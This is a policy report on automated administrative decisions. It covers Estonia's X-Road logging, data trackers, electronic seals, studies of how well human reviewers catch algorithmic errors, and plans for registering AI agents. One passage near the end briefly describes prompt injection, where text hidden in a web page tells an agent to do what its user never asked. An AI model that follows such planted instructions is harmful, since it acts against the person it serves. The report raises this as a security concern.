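Ministers are going ahead with AI projects before these doubts are settled. On the day it passed the law, parliament also approved €10.98 million for projects under Eesti.ai, the national AI development programme, whose aims include a more efficient public sector.

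### Dearer appeals

Earlier in the same sitting, members passed a separate act on the courts, 854 SE, by 56 votes to 8. According to the Riigikogu, it raises fees by an average of 50% in civil cases and 200% for appeals to administrative courts. The government said the increases were meant to cover part of the courts' rising costs, deter malicious and hopeless claims, and encourage the parties to compromise.

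People with little money can still apply for financial aid, and those who win can normally recover the fee from the agency. The increase is therefore hardest on people who earn too much for aid and are unsure whether they will win.

Suppose software overcharges a car owner by €40. If the court fee were €20, a stubborn owner might sue on principle, but at €60 the owner would have to risk more than the sum in dispute. If the same error affected 50,000 owners, the state would collect €2 million too much, and quite possibly no owner would find it worthwhile to sue. Few would have sued under the old fees either, because suing takes time. But one persistent person is enough to bring a software error before a judge, and the new fees make it less likely that anyone will.

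The fee rise also weakens the best argument for letting software interpret undefined concepts, which is that courts can fully correct a misreading. Parliament made appeals more expensive even though another of its acts relies on them more heavily than before.

The same reform lets administrative courts decide clear-cut cases without a hearing. Someone challenging a decision based on an obviously wrong figure should therefore get a judgment sooner. The change is riskier when a decision looks consistent because the relevant fact was never in a register. Jaan's permit is clear-cut on paper because the trees are old enough and the area is within the limit. The neighbour would have to get the spring into the written file, probably without a lawyer, for the judge to see that the case is not clear-cut.

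Under the act, Estonia's administrative courts will have 25 judges, apart from temporary increases in exceptional cases. They can review only a tiny share of software's decisions, so the agencies will have to make most corrections themselves. People can usually object to the agency first, without paying a court fee. If the same program then decided the objection, it would compare the same notification with the same register and approve the felling again. The 2026 reform therefore limits automation at this stage too. If someone objects to a €40 tax error, the official who reads the objection is now likely to be the last person to look at the case.

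## Estonia: logs, data trackers and electronic seals

An official reviewing an objection to an automated decision has to find out which data the software used. Estonia is well equipped for this because its agencies exchange data over X-Road, which by default signs, time-stamps and logs every message. X-Road connected 1,263 information systems and carried about 133 million queries a month when the national audit office, Riigikontroll, examined it in *X-tee haldus ja töökindlus* (2021).

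### One query, step by step

Suppose Liis, an official who handles family benefits, looks up an applicant named Kadri in the population register. According to the audit and the software's security specification, X-Road (2019), the query works like this:

1. Liis logs in to her own agency's software, which checks who she is and what she may do.
2. The software passes her request to the agency's security server, its gateway to X-Road. The server signs the request with the agency's key, encrypts it and sends it directly to the register's security server.
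3. The register's server checks the agency's certificate and its right to use this service. Liis can only make types of query that the register has prepared in advance.
4. The register's server signs the reply with the register's own key and sends it back.
5. Each server logs the request and the reply. No central body receives a copy.
6. About once a minute, each server asks an outside time-stamping service to certify that the new messages existed at that moment.

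The signatures and time stamps rely on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. If someone altered Kadri's address in the log, the hash would no longer match the one in the signature. To save work, the server combines the hashes of all new messages into one and has only that one stamped. It also stores the intermediate hashes that link each message to the stamp.

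Neither side can therefore change a message's content, sending organisation or time stamp unnoticed. Either could delete its own copy, but the other would still have one signed by the first. If time-stamping fails, the server by default keeps working for four hours and then stops exchanging messages, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road?* by NIIS, the Estonian-Finnish institute that develops the software.

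This proof does not cover what happens inside the agency, because the signature is the agency's and not Liis's. Her request can include her identity, and the register can require it, but X-Road relies on the agency to check who is at the keyboard. If a colleague used her computer while she was logged in, the log would name Liis. The log also cannot show whether she had a good reason to look.

Agencies can also log less. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes three settings: the server can store whole messages (the default), only their headers, or nothing. Logs that contain only headers cannot serve as evidence. NIIS explains elsewhere that the signature covers the whole message, so nobody can verify it once the content is gone. One argument for storing less is privacy, since a full log is itself a large collection of personal data.

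### What Kadri can see

Kadri has no access to the X-Road logs, and access alone would not be enough. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* says that the entries for one register may be spread over several servers and archives, which an administrator has to search by hand. It adds that officials also reach the same data by routes that X-Road does not log, such as a register's own software.

Estonia's data tracker is a page on the state portal eesti.ee. When a user logs in, the portal retrieves records about them from the connected registers and shows who used their data, when and for what purpose. If they find a query from an agency they have never dealt with, they can ask that agency to explain it. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the authority supplies a common protocol, but each register has to build its own connection.

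Joining the data tracker has so far been voluntary, and only a small share of registers have joined. In July 2026 the government's lawyers completed a draft law that would make the tracker compulsory for registers connected to X-Road. According to the explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson et al., 2026), the Information System Authority would supervise compliance, and agencies would have to justify any use of the exemptions.

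Even then, Kadri would not see everything. The duty would not cover registers outside X-Road, including systems that hold state secrets. A register could temporarily hide entries where another law allows it, which is presumably necessary during a criminal investigation. The draft also defines the tracker as an overview of data exchange, so a query might not appear if an employee of the population register opened Kadri's file in the register's own software.

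The entries would stay visible for three years, or less if a register's own rules set a shorter period. Sepp and colleagues chose three years to match the time limit for claiming damages from the state. But that limit runs from the day a person learns of the damage and who caused it. If Kadri first heard of a leak four years after the query, she could still claim damages, but the entry that would help her prove the leak might be gone.

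### Someone has to read the logs

Logs work best against individual officials who search records out of curiosity. Estonia's data protection inspectorate has fined police officers and health workers who looked people up without a work reason. An official named in the log has little defence if no case required the query.

But someone has to ask officials why they queried the data. Riigikontroll found in 2021 that only a few of the agencies it audited checked why others had queried their data. The interior ministry's IT centre did so most often. A quarter of the agencies that answered the auditors' survey said they did not always sign agreements on how recipients may use the data. The city of Tallinn signed none because it thought it offered too few services to need them. The auditors warned that this lack of control could lead to misuse.

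Regular inspection by outsiders can find errors that nobody would complain about. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who checks whether laws comply with the constitution and also acts as ombudsman, sends advisers to read the files on secret surveillance. The targets usually do not know they are being watched. In her 2024/2025 overview (Chancellor of Justice of Estonia, 2026), Chancellor Ülle Madise reports that two police stations had put the wrong person under surveillance. At Tartu Prison, officials had read more of a prisoner's correspondence than the court had allowed, though the prison quickly noticed and stopped. The advisers found these errors in case files, but outsiders could inspect X-Road logs in the same way.

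### Bank statements and number plates

In 2025 it emerged that several state agencies had been obtaining people's bank statements through the Enforcement Register, a database that the state was still setting up. The Chancellor of Justice of Estonia investigated and found that:

- agencies had made tens of thousands of queries to banks between 1 January 2024 and 28 February 2025
- the register was in use although the minister had not yet issued the regulation that had to govern it
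- the laws on access to banking information were too ambiguous to provide a clear legal basis for obtaining statements
- checks on whether queries were justified were a formality, and nobody outside the agencies supervised them

A bank statement can reveal a person's illnesses, debts and relationships, and the account holders did not know that officials had looked at theirs.

The agencies' queries evidently left enough of a record for someone to count them, but there was no clear law to judge them by and no outsider assigned to read them. An auditor with a perfect log could have confirmed who requested each statement, but not whether the request was lawful.

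On 1 July 2025 Madise asked the minister of justice and digital affairs to issue the regulation and introduce effective oversight. The minister issued it a week later. In August the ministry also proposed requiring every agency connected to the register to join the data tracker, so that people could see the queries about them. Madise welcomed this but objected that only the regulation listed the data agencies could view. In her opinion, parliament has to set such limits itself.

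A similar dispute arose in 2025 over police cameras that automatically recorded the number plates of passing cars. Critics objected that no law clearly authorised this. Madise had already warned the minister about recording devices in general, including cameras in public places, body cameras, drones and forest cameras. She argued that having the technology does not justify agencies acting unlawfully, and that parliament has to decide how far they may monitor people.

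An access log protects drivers even less than it protects account holders. It can show which officer searched the camera records, but the intrusion begins earlier, when the camera captures everyone who drives past. A plan by Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit to combine several state registers and analyse them for signs of money laundering would have the same problem. If software examined everyone in those registers, each person's data tracker could show the same entry, and nobody could tell from it whether they were under suspicion.

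### Why an access log does not explain a decision

Estonia's annual motor vehicle tax depends partly on a car's mass, age and emissions. Suppose Kadri expects a bill of €120 and gets one for €180. An access log would show that the tax authority had requested her car's details. If the servers stored whole messages, the log would also show the mass and emissions figures that the authority received, so she could prove any error in them. If the figures were right but the program used them wrongly, the log would not help her. She would need a decision record, which documents how the agency or its software reached the result.

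| Question | Access log | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested Kadri's data, and when? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Which figures did the register supply? | Only if the log stores whole messages | Yes |
| Which version of the rules did the program apply? | No | Yes |
| How did it get from the figures to €180? | No | Yes |
| Did an official assess anything? | No | Yes |

The difference would have mattered in Gothenburg, where an access log could have shown that the school placement software had fetched the children's addresses, which was proper, but not how it then measured the distances.

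Some systems provide part of an explanation. Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund uses a machine learning model called OTT to predict how likely jobseekers are to find work. It shows the counsellor the ten main factors affecting the person's prospects, and the counsellor makes the decision. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims had no such list. Madise's advisers watched counsellors use OTT in 2024, and she found that it did not infringe clients' rights, though she recommended that the fund tell the public more about it.

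A decision record also has limits, because the program may have correctly applied a bad rule. When Estonia introduced its car tax, owners had to pay for the whole year even if their car was destroyed in the first days of that year. A record of such a tax bill would have shown that the program followed the law. Parliament changed the rule within months, after Madise had challenged it as unconstitutional.

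### When does a tax decision get its seal?

An electronic seal is the digital counterpart of an agency's stamp. It shows which agency issued a document and when the agency sealed it, and makes later changes detectable. Unlike a digital signature, it does not require an official to enter a PIN, so software can add it.

In June 2026 the constitutional committee of the Riigikogu had to decide whether every automated decision needed an electronic seal. An early draft of the new § 7¹ of the Administrative Procedure Act had required one. The ministry removed the requirement because § 27 of the same act already regulated seals, but the Supreme Court considered that provision insufficient and wanted the requirement back.

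According to the committee's chairman, Ando Kiviberg, the court was mainly concerned with establishing when an agency had made a decision and whether it was valid. Systems often add the seal when they generate a document, which may be long after the decision. This can cause confusion if the law has changed in the meantime.

Illimar Pärnamägi, speaking for the ministry, used the car tax to explain why systems work this way. A tax decision first exists as database entries showing its content, recipient, date and payment deadlines, and it is valid in that form. The system creates and seals a separate file only when the owner downloads the decision. Pärnamägi saw no problem with the date, because the law already requires every decision to state it and deliberately falsifying it would be a crime. He also said the current practice had caused no significant difficulties.

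The ministry's answer deals with fraud but not honest mistakes. Suppose the tax authority sets Kadri's tax at €120 in February, and a faulty update changes the entry to €180 in March without changing the date. When she downloads the decision in April, the system seals a file that gives the amount as €180 and the date as February. The seal is genuine but proves only what the database contained in April. To discover the change, someone would have to check the database's change history. Erik Janson, who explained the technology to the committee, said that security standards for databases cover this. That may be true, but Kadri would have to rely on the authority's own records in a dispute with the authority.

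The committee voted six to one for a compromise the ministry had drafted. It requires agencies to add a seal to an automated decision unless the act lets them notify the person in any form they choose. Kiviberg said the Supreme Court's Ivo Pilving was ready to support this wording. Priit Sibul of Isamaa voted against it because he preferred the bill without the addition.

The new sentence does not specify when the agency must add the seal, so it does not clearly resolve the court's concern about timing. The exception mainly concerns favourable decisions, which have looser notification rules. This could be a problem with felling permits, because a neighbour who wants to challenge one may need to prove exactly when the agency issued it.

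As a result, Estonia may have better proof that the tax authority asked about Kadri's car than of what it then decided. X-Road normally time-stamps the query within about a minute, while the decision may not be sealed for months. The committee heard that sealing every decision automatically could require considerable development work, though nobody had assessed the effects in detail. Adapting X-Road's method might take less work. The tax authority could hash each decision when making it, combine the hashes and have the result time-stamped, without creating any documents. Kadri could then prove in April that the authority had set her tax at €120 in February.

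## How well human reviewers catch errors

A decision record can show that an official approved a case, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake in it. European law largely relies on officials to notice mistakes, and the GDPR, the AI Act and Finland's law on automated decisions all use human review as a safeguard.

Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in experiments and in job centres. They found that people obey computers less readily than critics often suppose, but are poor at catching important errors.

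### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
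|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The first result shows only that participants gave the algorithm no more weight than they gave a human expert. It does not show that they spotted bad advice, since an official who trusts computers and colleagues equally can still pass on mistakes from either.

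In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. This bias makes review unfair as well as unreliable, because reviewers are less likely to correct errors that affect some groups than errors that affect others.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparison group of Dutch officials who had missed the news. If the explanation is right, the effect may fade. At the student finance agency DUO, officials who chose students for home visits by hand had made the risk profile's bias worse.

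### Reviewing software that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. Each saw 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 chose unaided, 474 had advice from a "fair" model, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

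The researchers had trained the models on data from 528 real people, who had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done. They could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

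Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would have matched a model's advice 50% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model. The researchers therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

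Yet even this weak influence changed who was successful. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair model's advice they no longer did, and with the generic model's advice they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. People can reject a model's advice nearly half the time and still pass on its discrimination, because they do not necessarily reject the discriminatory part.

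The researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. But they found that these preferences influenced choices equally with and without a model. A simpler explanation is that participants combined the model's advice with their own preferences without correcting either.

The participants were not officials, and they had only a few euros at stake. They were also paid for picking good performers, not for being fair. An official who has to obey equality law and give reasons for a refusal might take more care.

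### Poland's three categories of jobseeker

Polish job centres provide evidence from real cases. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a program that sorted all unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a high total meant poor job prospects. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third.

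Every woman received one point for being a woman. A man with 59 points therefore stayed in the second profile, while a woman who gave the same answers had 60 and went into the third. People in the third profile had no access to most training and subsidised work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this exclusion may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

The program was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks questioned fewer than one in a hundred of its results. Yet GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff called the program useless for their everyday work.

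*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) combined interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of an automated system for profiling unemployed people still deferred to it. The study looked at electronic surveillance, management, working conditions and how clerks saw their responsibility for the decision. *How context matters* (2025), a later article on the same program, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected such circumstances. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, explains that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

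The official figure probably understates how often clerks disagreed with the program. Some worked around it without openly correcting it, and HIIG reports that some adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker wanted. Clerks entered the interview answers themselves, so they could presumably do this by choosing an answer worth fewer points. These cases would then appear in the statistics as agreement with the program.

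Thousands of clerks could correct individual results, but such workarounds helped only jobseekers with a sympathetic clerk. Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group that studied 100 labour offices, wanted jobseekers to have a right to appeal the result. It also persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the scheme to the Constitutional Court, which found the underlying law unconstitutional in 2018. That ruling led the government to drop the program the following year.

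### Language models in casework

The Polish program was a simple points system that a clerk could have checked by hand. Caseworkers now also use language models, whose mistakes are harder to see.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which researchers gave language models plans setting out goals for a family and caseworkers' day-to-day notes. The models could help trace how themes developed over a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases, where this takes a social worker's judgement.

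The study tested only the models, but it suggests why people would find it hard to check their work. If a model summarises 80 notes and misses the one about a relapse, the summary still looks complete. The caseworker can discover the omission only by remembering the note or reading all 80, and reading them all removes most of the time saved. The models also did worst on the cases with the most to read.

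Caseworkers may have little time to learn a system's weaknesses. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in European welfare services, reports that caseworkers must regularly adapt to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities change.

Recipients of US food benefits interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. They expected language models to make decisions more consistent, partly by helping to train caseworkers. The models might well reduce arbitrary differences, but an official who has learned the rules from a model is less likely to notice when it gets a rule wrong.

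Trials measuring how many errors officials catch when they check a language model's drafts are still hard to find. Agencies that rely on such checks are therefore mostly extrapolating from evidence on older, simpler software.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks it is a mistake to respond to weak review by demanding better review, as legal scholars usually do. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The least demanding restrict only decisions that software makes alone, while the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

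Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies require of them. In Green's account, requiring oversight still lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system, because the presence of a reviewer reassures lawmakers and the public. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the front-line official who was supposed to prevent the harm.

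The first step holds up fairly well, although the newer experiments suggest that reviewers also fail in ways other than deferring to the machine. The second step describes Udbetaling Danmark's position quite closely. The agency points to its officials while refusing outsiders the data they need to test its models.

The third step has less support in the countries covered here. In the Netherlands, a cabinet resigned and prosecutors declined to investigate officials. Finnish law places responsibility on the people who approve, test and monitor an automated system, which sensibly addresses Green's worry. But blame can also take less visible forms, such as a bad appraisal, that rarely reach a court or an inquiry.

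Green would keep human review and allow algorithms, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would see this justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. A Finnish agency already has to publish its decision to deploy an automated system, but it does not need outside approval.

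The Estonian parliament's hurried vote on its automation law suggests that political approval can also become a formality. Green's demand for evidence is the more valuable half of his proposal, because an agency can test its reviewers before launching a system whether or not politicians pay attention.

### The conditions for useful review

Green's critics can reply that review works if agencies organise it properly. The best evidence for this comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a fault that had caused the hotline's software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Staff could also compare the score with information about the call and the family.

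By contrast, participants in an online experiment cited by Walter (2023) could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. Walter concludes that people should monitor AI only in uses where they have proved effective at it. Time, reasons, authority, feedback and freedom from penalties might account for the difference.

The other conditions hardly matter if reviewers don't have enough time. An official who signs 200 proposals in a 7.5-hour working day has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists lack of time, context and skills as reasons why people rubber-stamp a computer's proposal. But having time is not enough by itself, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only 12 choices to make.

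Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation helps less than expected. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims were given no reasons. Gaudeul's participants could see how much nationality counted in the recommendations and were also warned, but they still passed on the discrimination. The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked.

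An explanation also covers only the information the software has. In Maria's housing allowance case, a reviewer would benefit more from seeing her payslip than from a better account of the calculation. The Allegheny study gives some support for this, although it did not compare the two directly.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) treats competence and the authority to change the output as part of the meaning of human intervention. The evidence suggests that formal authority is a poor predictor of what reviewers will do. Polish clerks had the authority to change outputs but seldom used it openly, while Allegheny staff needed permission to override scores and still overrode wrong ones.

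Penalties for disagreeing are harder to study, because few agencies would admit to having any. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. An agency can also discourage disagreement without threatening anyone. If an official must write a paragraph to reject a proposal but can accept it with one click, rejecting takes longer. Asking for a paragraph on a random sample of acceptances would reduce that difference.

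The same interviewees complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Benefits officials are more likely to hear about wrong approvals than wrong refusals, because an auditor may find a wrongly approved claim, but a person who was wrongly refused may simply go away. A Polish clerk could not learn whether someone in the third profile would have benefited from a training course, because that person usually could not take one. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims that contain known errors.

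Nearly all this research concerns officials who check a proposal before it takes effect. An official who handles an objection has an easier task, because someone has already said what is wrong. When Ville, the Finnish licence applicant, writes that his driving ban has expired, the official has one date to check. Officials are therefore probably more reliable when they reconsider a decision after a complaint than when they sign off every proposal, but reconsideration only helps people who complain.

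### Two offices with the same override rate

Agencies often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change, to show that their reviewers are doing their job. But a rate near zero does not necessarily mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, nor does a higher rate necessarily mean that they are exercising independent judgement.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit. Each case has only one right answer. Officials at each office change 50 of the recommendations.

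| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Wrong recommendations from the software | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials corrected | 36 | 20 |
| Right recommendations that officials made wrong | 14 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 18 | 210 |

The North office catches 90% of the software's errors and cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half. The South office catches 10% and makes more wrong decisions than it would have by following the software every time. Their override rates are identical because the rate includes all changes, whether or not they were improvements.

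The Polish figure has the same limitation, because clerks would have had little reason to change the categories if they had been nearly always right. The case against the clerks' review therefore depends on the other evidence, such as their low opinion of the program and the obstacles to changing a result.

To tell the two offices apart, an agency has to find out which decisions were right, including those that officials left unchanged. It could draw 100 files at random from each office and give them to experienced officials who cannot see the software's recommendation or the first official's decision. If their judgement is sound, they should find about two wrong decisions in the North office's files and about 21 in the South's. Larger samples would also show whether officials correct errors less often for some groups than for others. The method works less well where the law gives officials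 discretion, since two officials can then lawfully reach different decisions.

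## AI agents in and around government

An official who reviews a recommendation has one result to accept or reject, but an AI agent may take twenty steps before it produces a result, and a mistake in the third step can spoil all the later ones. Whom the agent works for largely determines who could notice that mistake and who has to answer for it.

Suppose Kadri, the Estonian car owner who expected a €120 tax bill, asks an agent on her phone to find out why the bill was €180. The agent logs in to the tax authority's website, compares the bill with her car's papers and files an objection. It is a citizen's agent and has no official powers. It can waste the authority's time with a false or pointless objection, but it can harm Kadri more, for example by sending her bank details to the wrong place.

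An official at the tax authority might use another agent to collect the car's details and draft a reply. The official still signs the reply, so the agent's mistakes reach Kadri only if the official misses them. That may happen often, because people are poor at correcting even much simpler software. The draft may also look complete even if the agent never opened the car's inspection record.

The authority could go further and let an AI agent search the register for odd emissions figures, correct them and issue new bills by itself. The agent would act with the authority's powers, and its bills would bind Kadri just as an official's would. Estonia's Supreme Court has doubted that the country's 2026 law on automatic procedure is adequate for such agents.

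In practice, it can be hard to distinguish preparing a decision from making it, which is why Finland's deputy ombudsman is looking into Humppila's use of AI.

Politicians tend to announce a more powerful agent than the one people can use.

| System | Whom it works for | What was promised | What exists or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code, Estonia | Citizens | Digital identities for the agents of people, companies and organisations | A bill that would let each person register one agent |
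| Bürokratt, Estonia | Public agencies | Public services through a virtual assistant | Help with finding information |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Public agencies | Government services delivered in a chat | Income certificates |
| Diella, Albania | Public agencies | Decisions on public tenders | Help with documents on the state portal |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Ministers | A seat in the cabinet | An advisory role |
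| TAMM AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Public agencies | An "AI public servant" | Routine renewals and payments |

### Estonia's plan to register agents

When an agent uses a website for someone today, it usually logs in as that person and can see and do everything they can. Stan (2026) explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that Estonia's digital identity system was built on the assumption that only humans have identity and accountability, so an agent can only borrow a person's credentials.

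On 17 June 2026, the day parliament passed the law on automatic procedure, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), a person or company could give an agent limited powers, for example only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act up to a certain sum. Michal said it had to be clear who was ultimately responsible, but the announcement did not specify who would pay if an agent exceeded its limits.

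The plan would extend the arrangements Estonians already use to act for one another. An accountant, for example, can file a company's tax return under their own name once the company has authorised them. The foreign press took the plan to be much bolder, and Bloomberg's headline said that Estonia would grant AI bots legal rights. Ilves (2026), Estonia's former government chief information officer, replied in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation*, that nobody was now aiming to give agents rights or legal personhood.

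Comparing an AI agent to an accountant is helpful, but only the accountant can be sued or lose clients for filing a false return. If Kadri's agent makes a false statement to the tax authority, the authority can pursue only Kadri. She may then have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but her contract may well exclude it.

### Twelve days to comment

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications allowed 12 days for comments on its draft law on AI agents. The Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported on 19 October that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while the other ministries were silent (*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности*, 2026).

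A week later, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, described a smaller plan. The ministry had first wanted to let people and companies register several agents each. Now only individuals could register agents, and only one each. The government would see how this worked before deciding on anything further.

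Starting small is sensible, but this version leaves out companies, which file tax returns and reports far more often than Kadri does and would probably gain the most. The limit of one agent may also work against narrow permissions. If Kadri wants separate agents for her taxes and her medical appointments, she can either register only one of them or give a single agent access to both kinds of data.

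Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the 12-day deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it. Missing the deadline did not necessarily mean that a ministry rejected the draft, but the response did not show strong support.

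The most important technical objection came from Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, who said that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs a way to prove that it is the registered one and a way to sign, both about as secure as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, Ansper told ERR, a weakly protected agent with broad authority could reduce overall security.

To sign a document in Kadri's name, a thief now needs her card or phone and her PIN. If her agent can submit the same document and only a password protects the agent, the thief needs only the password. An attacker can also misuse the agent without stealing anything, by hiding text in a web page that instructs any agent reading it to do something its user never asked for. If the agent follows those instructions, even perfect authentication would not help, because the request would come from Kadri's own agent.

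On 12 November the cabinet approved the bill, which parliament still has to pass. It would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique agent code (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

### What the code would and would not show

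If parliament passes the bill, Kadri could register a code for her agent, and a shared register would link the code to her. The agent would give the code when it files her objection. The tax authority would look up the code, find Kadri's name and record that her agent, not Kadri herself, sent the objection.

The code would make the log more informative. The present log would show only that someone had logged in as Kadri, which would be evidence against her if she later said that she never sent the objection. With the code, the authority could see that software had sent it and ask her what she had told the software to do.

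But the code alone would not answer that question, because it would show whose agent it is but not what that person allowed it to do or whether it kept to that. Teige also thinks the harder question is who authorised the action. In June the government promised limits on each agent's powers, but Liina Vahtras, the minister for economic affairs and industry, now describes the code mainly as a way to tell people apart from machines acting in their name. She also says it does not give agents identities of their own, which is more accurate than the June references to "digital identities for AI agents".

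The record would also depend on people's willingness to use the code. If an agent logged in with Kadri's own credentials, the record would show only Kadri. The authority could therefore trust a code that identifies an agent, but it could not assume that a human had acted whenever the code was missing.

*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes the agency's separate two-year, €1 million project, which began in May 2026. The project is to work out how a public service can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. It distinguishes between reading information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for another, so Kadri's agent could be free to read her tax bill but have to ask her before objecting to it.

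RIA also wants people to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions and to find out afterwards what it did and under which authority. These are the right aims, and they come closer to answering Ansper's concerns than a number in a register does. But in late October, RIA had not yet set a date for consulting suppliers, and the pilot, which will test a single service, had not started. Parliament could therefore introduce the code well before agencies have a common way to check what the agent behind it may do.

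The bill regulates the agents that people use to deal with government, not the agents that agencies use themselves, although the name "agent code" could easily give the impression that it covers both. The tax authority's own agent would need no code to correct a register or issue a tax bill, because it would act for the authority, not for Kadri. Kadri could not learn from her own agent's code whether the authority had used an agent on her case, which steps it took or whether an official had looked at the result. For that she depends on the law on automatic procedure and the GDPR.

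Bürokratt, the best-known assistant used by Estonian agencies, has a limited role. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a virtual assistant that understands everyday Estonian, helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative if it cannot help. It does not decide anyone's case, but it can still mislead someone about a benefit or a deadline.

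### Ukraine's income certificates

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI in September 2025 on Diia, the state's online services portal, and presented it as the world's first national AI agent to provide government services. Users type requests in ordinary language. Its first service was an income certificate, which people need for things like loans and benefit applications.

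Diia.AI helps citizens on the state's behalf. The ministry decides what it can do and can switch it off, and the certificate has value because a public body issues it. Its powers were much narrower than those of the tax authority's hypothetical agent. The model had to interpret the person's request, but the income figures came from government records, and it did not decide whether anyone was entitled to anything.

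This makes responsibility fairly simple. If the certificate shows the wrong income, the error is in the records, and the body that keeps them must correct them, as it would for a certificate ordered through a form. The user will probably notice, because most people know roughly what they earn. If Diia.AI produces the wrong document, the user can order another. An ordinary record of who requested which certificate, and when, is enough to resolve either mistake.

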